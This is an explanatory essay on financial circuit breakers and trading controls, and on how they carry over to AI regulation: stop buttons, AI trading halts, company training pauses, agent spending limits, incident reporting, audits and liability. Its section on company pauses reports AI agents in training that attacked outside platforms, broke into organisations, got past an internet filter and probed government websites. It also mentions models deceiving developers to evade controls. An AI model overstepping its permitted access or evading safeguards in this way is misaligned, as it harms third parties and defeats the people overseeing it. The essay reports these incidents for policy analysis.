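A whole market can crash even when every trading firm stays within its own limits, as happened in the US Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. American exchanges have since added rules for halting trading in a single share and tightened the rules for halting the whole market. A few exchanges have also tried to slow trading permanently.

### The Flash Crash

Share prices were already falling that day because investors feared Greece would default on its debts. The sharpest fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would lower the price more than usual.

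Two minutes later a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It left the job to a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the company had used a mixture of manual trading and programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time they took about 20 minutes. The joint report by the SEC and CFTC, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises, gives this sequence:

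| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up. The E-mini falls about 3 per cent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders rapidly buy and resell contracts among themselves. They trade more than 27,000 but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price drops another 1.7 per cent. |
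| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's system pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares and funds keep falling, a few of them to a cent. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop. |

The rapid passing of contracts mattered because the program based its rate of selling on trading volume. If two firms pass the same 100 contracts back and forth ten times, volume rises by 1,000 contracts and the program sells another 90, although neither firm wants to hold any more than before. At the same rate, the program would sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to the 27,000 that high-frequency traders exchanged in those 14 seconds, 12 times the number those traders had kept.

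The size of the sale can't explain the crash by itself. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, while prices were rising. The difference was the supply of buyers. At the lowest point, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning.

The Chicago exchange's pause was automatic. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that it triggers when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or about 0.6 per cent. During the five-second pause, traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then reopened, as it does every morning, with an auction that matched waiting buyers and sellers at a single price.

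Programs can send new orders within five seconds, but a person can't work out why a market is falling in that time. Buyers might have returned without the pause, and one recovery isn't enough to show whether the pause caused it. Still, the price started rising almost as soon as trading resumed, and the joint report treats the episode as evidence that a pause can restore order.

The pause did not cover individual shares. At about the same moment, many programs that traded them stopped because they had reached limits set by their firms. Staff then had to work out whether their data was wrong, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Many firms reduced the amount they offered to trade, and a significant number withdrew completely. Each firm had good reason to be cautious, but together they removed most of the buyers.

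Orders to sell at the best available price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that market makers posted because the rules required them always to quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, sold for a cent. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $17 did not get it back, because that price was within the limit.

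No firm had to malfunction for this to happen. The fund company's program followed its instructions, high-frequency traders kept their holdings within their usual range, and the market makers' safety limits worked. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, who pleaded guilty in 2016 over large sell orders he had meant to cancel. His orders probably added to the pressure earlier in the afternoon, but his program had stopped shortly before the steepest fall.

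Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders caused the crash, using records of every E-mini trade by account. They identified 16 high-frequency traders from their behaviour over the previous three days. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. As the market fell, the relationship between trading and price changed significantly for slower market makers but not for high-frequency traders.

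Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 draft that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of slower participants. The published version avoids causal claims because prices and traders' holdings affect each other. This evidence suggests that high-frequency traders amplified a fall they did not start. Their normal trading could still do harm, because selling 2,000 contracts has a far larger effect when buyers are disappearing.

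### Two kinds of circuit breaker

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but none of them triggered. According to the SEC, the lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. The Dow was down about 9 per cent at its worst. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading that late in the day, because the threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

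Exchanges tightened the thresholds in 2013 and switched to the broader S&P 500. SEC's *Stock market circuit breakers* sets out the current rules, which measure the fall from the previous day's closing level:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens to trading |
|---|---|
| 7 per cent | Stops for 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13 per cent | Stops for another 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
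| 20 per cent | Stops for the rest of the day |

The other kind of circuit breaker covers a single security. Soon after the Flash Crash, regulators and exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. They later replaced it with a system of price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down. If a large company's share has averaged $100 over the past five minutes, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares, and many double in width in the last 25 minutes of the day.

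Price bands deal better with trades like those in Accenture shares than the earlier rule did. That rule paused trading after a share had moved too far, when someone might already have sold for a cent. A band blocks that sale, much as a firm's pre-trade control would, but it applies to every firm at once.

### What happened when trading stopped

The bands were tested hardest on Monday 24 August 2015, when fear about China's economy set off a worldwide sell-off. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the E-mini fell to its daily limit, 5 per cent below Friday's close, before American stock exchanges opened. Trading in individual securities halted 1,278 times that day.

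Most of these halts affected exchange-traded products, which are mainly funds that investors buy and sell like shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than those shares and sell it when it is more expensive. That morning, safeguards against a severe sell-off kept nearly half of the underlying shares from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Traders could not tell what the funds were worth, so few wanted to buy them. One Vanguard fund, which held shares in makers of everyday goods, briefly fell 32 per cent while those shares fell about 9 per cent.

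As the funds fell, they triggered more halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,058 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that, according to the SEC's study, opening procedures and trading rules made the situation worse. But about 80 per cent of exchange-traded products did not halt, so the bands did not fail everywhere.

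InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* describes a survey in which fund providers, market makers and exchange officials agreed that the rules should change but disagreed on how. Some wanted fewer halts. The exchanges later coordinated their reopenings, so trading in a halted security has to restart on its main exchange before it can resume elsewhere.

China's experiment went worse. From January 2016, trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 per cent. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent in seven minutes. Three days later the market closed 29 minutes after opening, including the 15-minute halt, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). The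 regulator suspended the rule that evening, on its fourth day in force.

Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that the Chinese regulator denied the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump, but admitted it had done more harm than good. Investors complained that the two thresholds were too low and too close together. Once trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell had to do so before the index fell another 2 per cent, or wait until the next day.

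Economists call this pull towards a limit the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain it with a model of two investors, one more optimistic than the other. The optimist normally borrows to buy more shares, but sells before the price reaches the limit because a halt could leave them unable to sell the shares and repay the loan. The price then depends more on the pessimist, so it falls further and a halt becomes more likely.

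The model leaves out panic and poor information, the problems that halts are meant to address. It can therefore show the harms of a halt but not whether the benefits outweigh them. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found that circuit breakers could make investors better or worse off overall.

There is some evidence for the magnet effect in real markets. Chen's group studied E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020 and found that as the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile and further falls became more likely. However, a market in crisis is both more volatile and more likely to be near a threshold, so it is hard to tell how much the limit itself contributed. Studies of the Chinese episode disagree about whether there was a magnet effect. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts added to volatility and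 made the market take longer to reach a new price.

The United States had seen something similar in October 1997, the only time its market-wide breaker triggered before 2020. The thresholds were then fixed point falls in the Dow, which became smaller in percentage terms as share prices rose. Trading stopped for half an hour after a fall of only 4.5 per cent. It resumed at 3:06 p.m., and 24 minutes later the Dow reached the next threshold, which closed the market early. Officials then switched to percentage thresholds and set them much further apart.

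The wider American thresholds worked better in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading halted on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, the first time less than five minutes after the market opened (Morris, 2020, *Wall Street circuit breakers*). The S&P 500 closed between 5 and 12 per cent down on those days but never reached the second threshold, so there was no repeat of the Chinese rush from one limit to the next.

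That does not prove the halts helped. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports Chen's view that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction before the halts and would probably have coped without them. Investors had learned that much of the world economy was about to shut, so lower share prices were a reasonable response. A 15-minute pause could give them time to think about the news but could not improve it.

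Cryptocurrency markets show what can happen without a common halt. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices collapsed. Many traders had borrowed heavily. Someone who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls 10 per cent, so the exchange automatically sells the bitcoin before that point. Those sales lower the price further and trigger automatic sales of other borrowers' holdings. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

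Crypto trades around the clock on many exchanges in different countries. If one had stopped, its customers would have been unable to close their positions while prices kept falling elsewhere. But a pause might have given Binance, the largest exchange, time to catch a fault that caused at least part of the damage. A token called USDe, which normally trades at about a dollar, fell to roughly 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar on other exchanges. Binance used its own prices to value the tokens that customers had pledged against their loans, so it closed positions that were still sound. It later paid about $283 million in compensation for errors of this kind.

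### Slowing every order

A trading halt applies only in an emergency. Some economists and exchanges want to change ordinary trading, because they think the race to be fastest is wasteful even when nothing goes wrong.

Market makers race to cancel out-of-date offers before other firms can "snipe" them by trading at the old price. Exchanges usually handle messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a market maker tries to cancel while nine equally fast firms try to snipe, the market maker loses nine times out of ten. To cover these losses, market makers charge everyone else slightly more to trade.

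IEX, which became a full American exchange in 2016, slows incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. Many of its customers use orders whose prices follow those on other exchanges, and IEX updates these orders without the delay. By the time a sniper's order gets through the cable, the old price has usually gone. The delay would not help if it applied equally to these updates, because it would not change who arrives first.

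IEX's speed bump has not caused the disruption that some rivals predicted, but few American exchanges have copied it. NYSE American introduced the same delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. IEX handles only a few per cent of US share trading, and investors who don't like the delay can trade elsewhere, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen if every exchange had to slow down.

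In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change. They compared the prices of the E-mini and a fund that follows the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, faster technology cut the typical time traders had to profit from a gap between the two prices from 97 milliseconds to seven, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

Their solution is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. A firm that is faster by a time d gains an advantage only if news arrives in the last moments of the period, when it can respond and its rival cannot. If the period lasts T, the chance of this is:

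d / T

A lead of 100 microseconds over a period of 100 milliseconds therefore matters for one piece of news in a thousand. The rest of the time, both firms submit their orders in time, and the one offering the better price wins.

Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured what such a change might save in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, which included the losers' failed attempts in each race, while ordinary trading data shows only who won. Shares in each of the largest British companies had about one race per minute. The most common length was between five and ten microseconds, at least 25,000 times shorter than a quick human reaction. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

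A single race was usually worth very little, and together the races cost about 50p on every £10,000 traded. But the researchers estimated that removing them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent, and that such races were worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure depends on a few weeks of British data, so it is much less certain than the length of the races.

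The legal scholar Frank Pasquale goes further, arguing in *Law's Acceleration of Finance* (2015) that many high-frequency trading strategies should be eliminated. The usual reply is that fast traders also supply liquidity, and that other investors would pay more without them. In 2012 Canada's regulator began charging firms by the number of messages they sent, which provided a useful test. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that message traffic from algorithms fell by 30 per cent and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 9 per cent.

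This is good evidence against driving out fast traders indiscriminately, but weaker evidence for protecting the race for speed, because a charge on messages penalises both snipers and market makers who update their prices. Batch auctions would let market makers keep quoting while removing most of the reward for being microseconds faster. It is uncertain how well they would work if a large market relied on them. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading.

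Neither proposal would have done much about the Flash Crash. The E-mini's steepest fall lasted more than four minutes, so a delay of 350 microseconds would have been too short to matter. Batch auctions might have reduced how rapidly programs passed contracts to one another, but they could not have replaced the missing buyers.

### What a halt needs

An automatic halt needs a trigger that a machine can measure. Price is the obvious candidate, but a price can fall 7 per cent either because the market has broken down or because events have made the assets worth less. Chen therefore recommends looking for more direct signs of disorderly trading. The Chicago exchange's pause came closer to this, since it depended on whether enough orders remained to keep the next trades within a normal price range. A trigger also has to suit its market. A 5 per cent fall in a day was far more common in China than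 in the United States, so the Chinese rule would have stopped trading often even without a magnet effect.

A halt must also cover every venue where the same trading could continue. American stock and futures exchanges agree to stop together when the S&P 500 reaches a threshold, and regulators can penalise an exchange that breaks the rules. In 2010 the Chicago exchange could pause the E-mini but not individual shares in New York, some of which kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Crypto exchanges would have to agree on a trigger, and each would have a reason to stay open while its competitors were closed.

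A halt works only if the harm stops when trading stops, or if someone can undo it afterwards. Share trades are unusually easy to undo. In the United States, buyers and sellers exchange money and shares one business day after they trade, which leaves time to cancel mistakes.

Cancelling a trade can still hurt people who relied on it. Suppose a firm buys a collapsing share at $10 and immediately sells it elsewhere for $30. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm owes a share it no longer has, and may have to buy one at $40. Trading firms told investigators of the Flash Crash that fear of such losses had made them less willing to buy when buyers were most needed.

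Regulators and exchanges responded by setting clearer rules for which trades to cancel. Two years later, exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks that Knight Capital's router had disrupted, and Knight had to bear most of its losses. Crypto exchanges are less able to reverse mistakes. An exchange can correct a customer's balance in its own records, but it usually cannot take coins back once the customer has moved them to a private wallet.

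## Which of these tools have reached AI rules?

Lawmakers have adopted incident reporting for AI more readily than any other tool used for cars, explosives and trading. EU law includes provisions for emergency stops, but they do not yet apply. Licences and strict liability for AI developers are still mostly proposals, and some of the AI measures that most closely copy trading controls are voluntary.

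| Tool | Where it stands for AI | Link to an older regime |
|---|---|---|
| Stop function | EU law for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | EU product-safety law |
| Market-wide halt for AI trading | Under study at the Bank of England | Explicit, to circuit breakers and kill switches |
| Limits on an agent's actions | Company practice and proposals | Explicit in some proposals, to trading controls |
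| Pause in training | Voluntary company decisions | Resemblance only |
| Incident reports | Law in California, New York and the EU | Closest to cybersecurity law |
| Independent audits | New York City law for hiring software, and an Illinois measure for AI developers | Closest to financial auditing |
| Licence to develop AI | Proposals, though China checks public chatbots before launch | More often to drug approval than to driving or explosives |
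| Strict liability | Proposal | Explicit, to the legal doctrine that covers blasting |

### A stop button in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to let a person override a system's output and interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The interrupted system must halt in a safe state.

High-risk systems include AI for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in some products that already need safety checks. Trading is not on the list. Agents that write code or pay bills are not on it either, unless someone uses them for a listed purpose. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

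The stop button most closely resembles the red emergency button on factory machines, which EU law has long required. Cutting the power usually makes a machine safe, but a safe state is harder to define for software in the middle of a task. Cruise's designers thought pulling over was safe, but one of their taxis dragged a woman along the road while pulling over. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records could leave both the old and new copies incomplete.

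Article 14 also doesn't specify when to press the stop button. RTS 6, the EU regulation on trading algorithms, requires alerts within five seconds of a problem, but the AI Act has no comparable time limit. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign supervision to people with enough training and authority. That might have helped at Knight Capital, where staff had 45 minutes to disconnect the router and did not, but it would not help with harm that takes less than a second.

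The AI Act generally requires only that a human supervisor be able to step in, not that they approve each decision. The main exception is software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. With such software, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

High-risk AI systems must also keep automatic logs, usually for at least six months, while EU trading firms must keep their order records for five years. Six months may be too short if bias in a hiring system takes a year to discover.

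The largest general-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, much like a vehicle recall. A company can take its own service offline quickly, but it can't retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

California nearly adopted a broader kill switch in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down all copies under their control completely, including during training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky.

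### Halting AI traders

The Bank of England is considering the most literal transfer of trading rules, applying them to AI that trades. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank told Parliament in April that it was using simulations to study AI's risks to the financial system. It was responding to a committee that had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach. The simulations focus on herding, in which many agents respond to the same event by selling at the same time.

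Breeden (2026) described the work in more detail in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as the Bank's deputy governor. The Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The simulations could also test remedies, such as building public policy aims into the agents' goals. Another remedy is guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a question to investigate and did not propose a rule.

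It isn't obvious what a special trading halt for AI would add, since existing circuit breakers respond to prices and so already stop AI agents along with everyone else. A new one might suspend only the agents that rely on a faulty model, but the exchange would need to know which model was used for each order. EU law requires labels that identify a firm's algorithm, but these may not reveal that 50 firms are all using the same supplier's language model.

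Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic", and that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), reporting the speech for Reuters, called it a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was more cautious in September. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* quotes him as writing that regulation is not "the right place to start", and that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" must come first. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he wanted models tested both before and after deployment. A trade press headline read *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*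 (Popowicz, 2026), but the published quotations are vaguer and concern advanced AI in general rather than trading.

Bailey's sequence makes sense for the engineering, since nobody should rely on an untested stop. It works less well for authority, because someone must already have the legal power to order a halt when one is needed, and a voluntary test does not provide that power. *AI in Capital Markets*, from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, asks whether authorities should have further powers to act when interactions between models disrupt a market.

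There may be time to decide, because human traders said in November that agentic traders were "a long way off" (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). Breeden reported that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

But agents can enter markets without a trading firm. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a river scientist who had never traded describes using an AI coding tool to build a platform that runs unsupervised on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. RTS 6 applies to investment firms, so it would not normally cover a hobbyist. An exchange could still limit each customer's account, much as brokers do under the American Market Access Rule. One person's experiment is little evidence of how common this is, but it suggests that cost no longer keeps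 amateurs out.

International guidance has so far concentrated on what happens inside financial firms. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the major economies, proposed a "menu" of 12 practices to help firms manage AI from design to deployment (FSB, 2026). They include human oversight and explainability, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) presented the report as a call for new controls, but the FSB only "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to it. Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* said a final version was due later in the year.

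### Pauses at the AI companies

Two leading AI companies halted some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks and affected training meant to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

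Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

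Unlike circuit breakers, these pauses did not follow published rules. Investors can look up how far the S&P 500 must fall to halt trading and how long the halt will last, but outsiders could not have known beforehand which incident would make OpenAI stop training or what would let it start again. AI companies do publish capability levels at which they promise stronger safeguards, but that is different from promising to stop for a set period after a specified event. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported.

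A company that decides for itself when to pause can respond to an incident that no rule-writer foresaw. But it is judging its own conduct, and it loses money every day it stays paused while its rivals carry on. Crypto exchanges face the same pressure in a crash. Still, the pauses show that a large developer can stop major training work for weeks, which critics of mandatory halts might have doubted.

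### Trading controls for a single agent

Phil Venables, the former Goldman Sachs security chief, mapped trading controls onto AI agents in May 2026. The idea translates fairly directly, at least on paper. The table takes some of the main controls on trading programs and gives the nearest equivalent for an agent:

| Trading program | AI agent | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on order size and total position | Cap on each payment and on total spending | Many harmful actions cost nothing |
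| Execution throttle | Cap on how often the agent can repeat an action | Ordinary office work is often repetitive |
| Testing away from the live market | Trial run in a copy of the company's systems | An agent can take on jobs that nobody tested |
| Label on every order | Separate identity and passwords for each agent | One agent may pass work to another |
| Kill switch | Cancel the agent's access and any actions in the queue | Nobody can unsend an email |
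| Audit trail | Log that the agent cannot edit | A record of an action may not explain it |

Software companies already use many of these controls for ordinary programs, so little of this needs inventing. But it matters where a company puts them. An agent may misread or ignore an instruction never to spend more than £5,000, whereas a bank that rejects larger payments enforces the limit regardless of the agent's reasoning. Knight's error checks failed for a similar reason, since they came before the router that produced the bad orders.

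meelod draws a looser lesson from finance. On this view AI doesn't need a literal circuit breaker, but its supervisors do need to stop approving actions one at a time and start deciding in advance which actions are possible.

Suppose a small company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The bank rejects any payment over £5,000, and any that would take the day's total over £20,000. It accepts at most ten payments an hour and logs each one. The finance manager can cut off the agent's access with a click.

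One morning a bug makes the agent pay the same £400 invoice repeatedly. At one payment a second, it would spend £24,000 in the first minute. The rate limit holds it to £4,000 an hour, and the daily limit stops it after 50 payments, which takes about five hours. If the manager looks at the log before lunch, they can stop it sooner with the kill switch. A check that blocked the third identical payment would have limited the loss to one extra £400 payment.

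The same controls would miss a fraudster who poses as a regular supplier and emails the agent new bank details. The agent updates its records and pays the fraudster £4,800 a week. Each payment matches a real invoice and falls within every limit. The log shows the usual supplier's name, so the manager has no reason to use the kill switch. If the real supplier takes four weeks to complain, the company will have lost £19,200.

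Trading programs on an exchange don't have this problem. A clearing house usually stands between buyer and seller, and the program doesn't choose whose bank account receives the money. An agent that makes payments does choose, so it needs a control that trading rules never had to include. The company could keep a list of approved accounts that the agent can't change, and have someone phone the supplier before adding a new one. New accounts are rare, and routine payments would stay automatic.

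The law on payments by AI agents is unsettled. Breeden asks how customers can give secure consent to a series of purchases by an agent, and who should pay when one is mistaken or fraudulent. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should change.

### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reporting has moved from proposal to law within about two years. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act applies a reporting requirement to similar companies from January 2027. The EU has one set of reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems.

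| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, largest general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by member states |

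A voluntary EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". Companies that sign it agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten days.

California usually gives AI developers 15 days to report an incident, much longer than the 24 hours American explosives dealers have to report a theft. But a developer may need days to establish what an agent did and why, whereas a dealer can count what is missing from a magazine. New York gives developers 72 hours, the same deadline its Department of Financial Services already sets for banks and insurers to report a cyberattack. The state has put its new AI office in that department.

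The definition of a reportable incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. So a developer might not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone or deceiving the developer. Car makers in the United States must report some crashes in which nobody is hurt, which gives the regulator far more chances to spot a fault early.

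SB 53 grew partly out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. The report cites tobacco and fossil-fuel companies as cautionary examples of industries that withhold evidence of harm. It could also have cited General Motors' concealment of its ignition-switch defect and Cruise's incomplete crash reports.

The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. SB 53 applies its fullest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of that amount, and the EU could fine a company of that size at least 15 times as much. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than its fines did, but neither American law requires developers to hold a comparable permit that the state could revoke.

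SB 53 does not require developers to report how many tasks their agents carried out, so nobody can calculate an incident rate. NHTSA's crash reports for automated cars have the same gap.

### Audits and licences

An audit checks a company's claims before something goes wrong. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required them every year. Both go beyond RTS 6, which lets trading firms assess themselves.

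New York City already requires audits for one kind of AI. Since July 2023, employers there may use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. An audit rule for AI developers would need a clearer test of who has to comply.

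AI auditing would also need a definite standard to audit against. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with its bank statements, using standards that accountants have refined for generations. AI auditors can check whether a developer followed its own safety policy, but they have no agreed way to decide whether the policy is good enough. An auditor who confirmed in 2012 that Knight's existing controls worked would have been correct but still missed the problem. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer also has a reason to be less thorough.

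Licensing would let a regulator refuse permission at the outset. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested it to the US Senate in May 2023 for models above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced models, audit them and collect incident reports. Congress did not pass the proposal. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

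China comes closest to requiring a licence for AI. Companies that offer chatbots to the public there generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. The assessment deals mainly with what a chatbot may produce, including politically sensitive content, so it is poor evidence of how well a licence would prevent accidents caused by AI agents.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the cost of building a capable model keeps falling, so people without licences will eventually be able to build one. They also worry that licensing would concentrate the market in a few companies. If most products then relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all. They would rather strengthen the systems that attackers are likely to target.

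Explosives licences keep most of the dangerous material in known hands, but they were not enough on their own, so governments added controls on precursor chemicals. Nobody has an AI equivalent of the quantity-distance table, which sets how far a given amount of explosive must be kept from people and buildings. Until someone does, an AI licence would certify that a company had followed certain procedures, without showing that its model was safe. Lawmakers have started with compute thresholds, but only to decide which developers have duties.

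### Who should pay?

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category in which most American courts already place blasting. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe, so even careful developers impose a serious risk on other people.

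Strict liability alone would not cover the worst cases, because no developer could afford the damages and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to sue in. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer had risked much greater harm, even if the developer had not been reckless.

A simplified example shows how large these damages could be. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster that no company could pay for. The expected cost of the disaster is:

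$100 billion × 1/10,000 = $10 million

The court can collect only if the smaller accident happens, so to make the developer pay the full $10 million on average, it would have to charge 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay. The fertiliser company in West, Texas, had far too little cover.

An award like that would probably not survive an appeal under current US law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and these would be 100 times the compensation. Estimating the probabilities is an even bigger problem. A jury can hear evidence about what an accident cost, but experts might disagree by a factor of a thousand about the chance of a disaster that never happened, and the damages would change by the same factor.

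Courts might also refuse to put AI in the same category as blasting, because they generally exclude activities in common use and hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots. This exclusion is why American drivers are liable only for negligence, even though driving kills tens of thousands of people a year. Weil's proposal is stronger if the activity in question is building the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies do.

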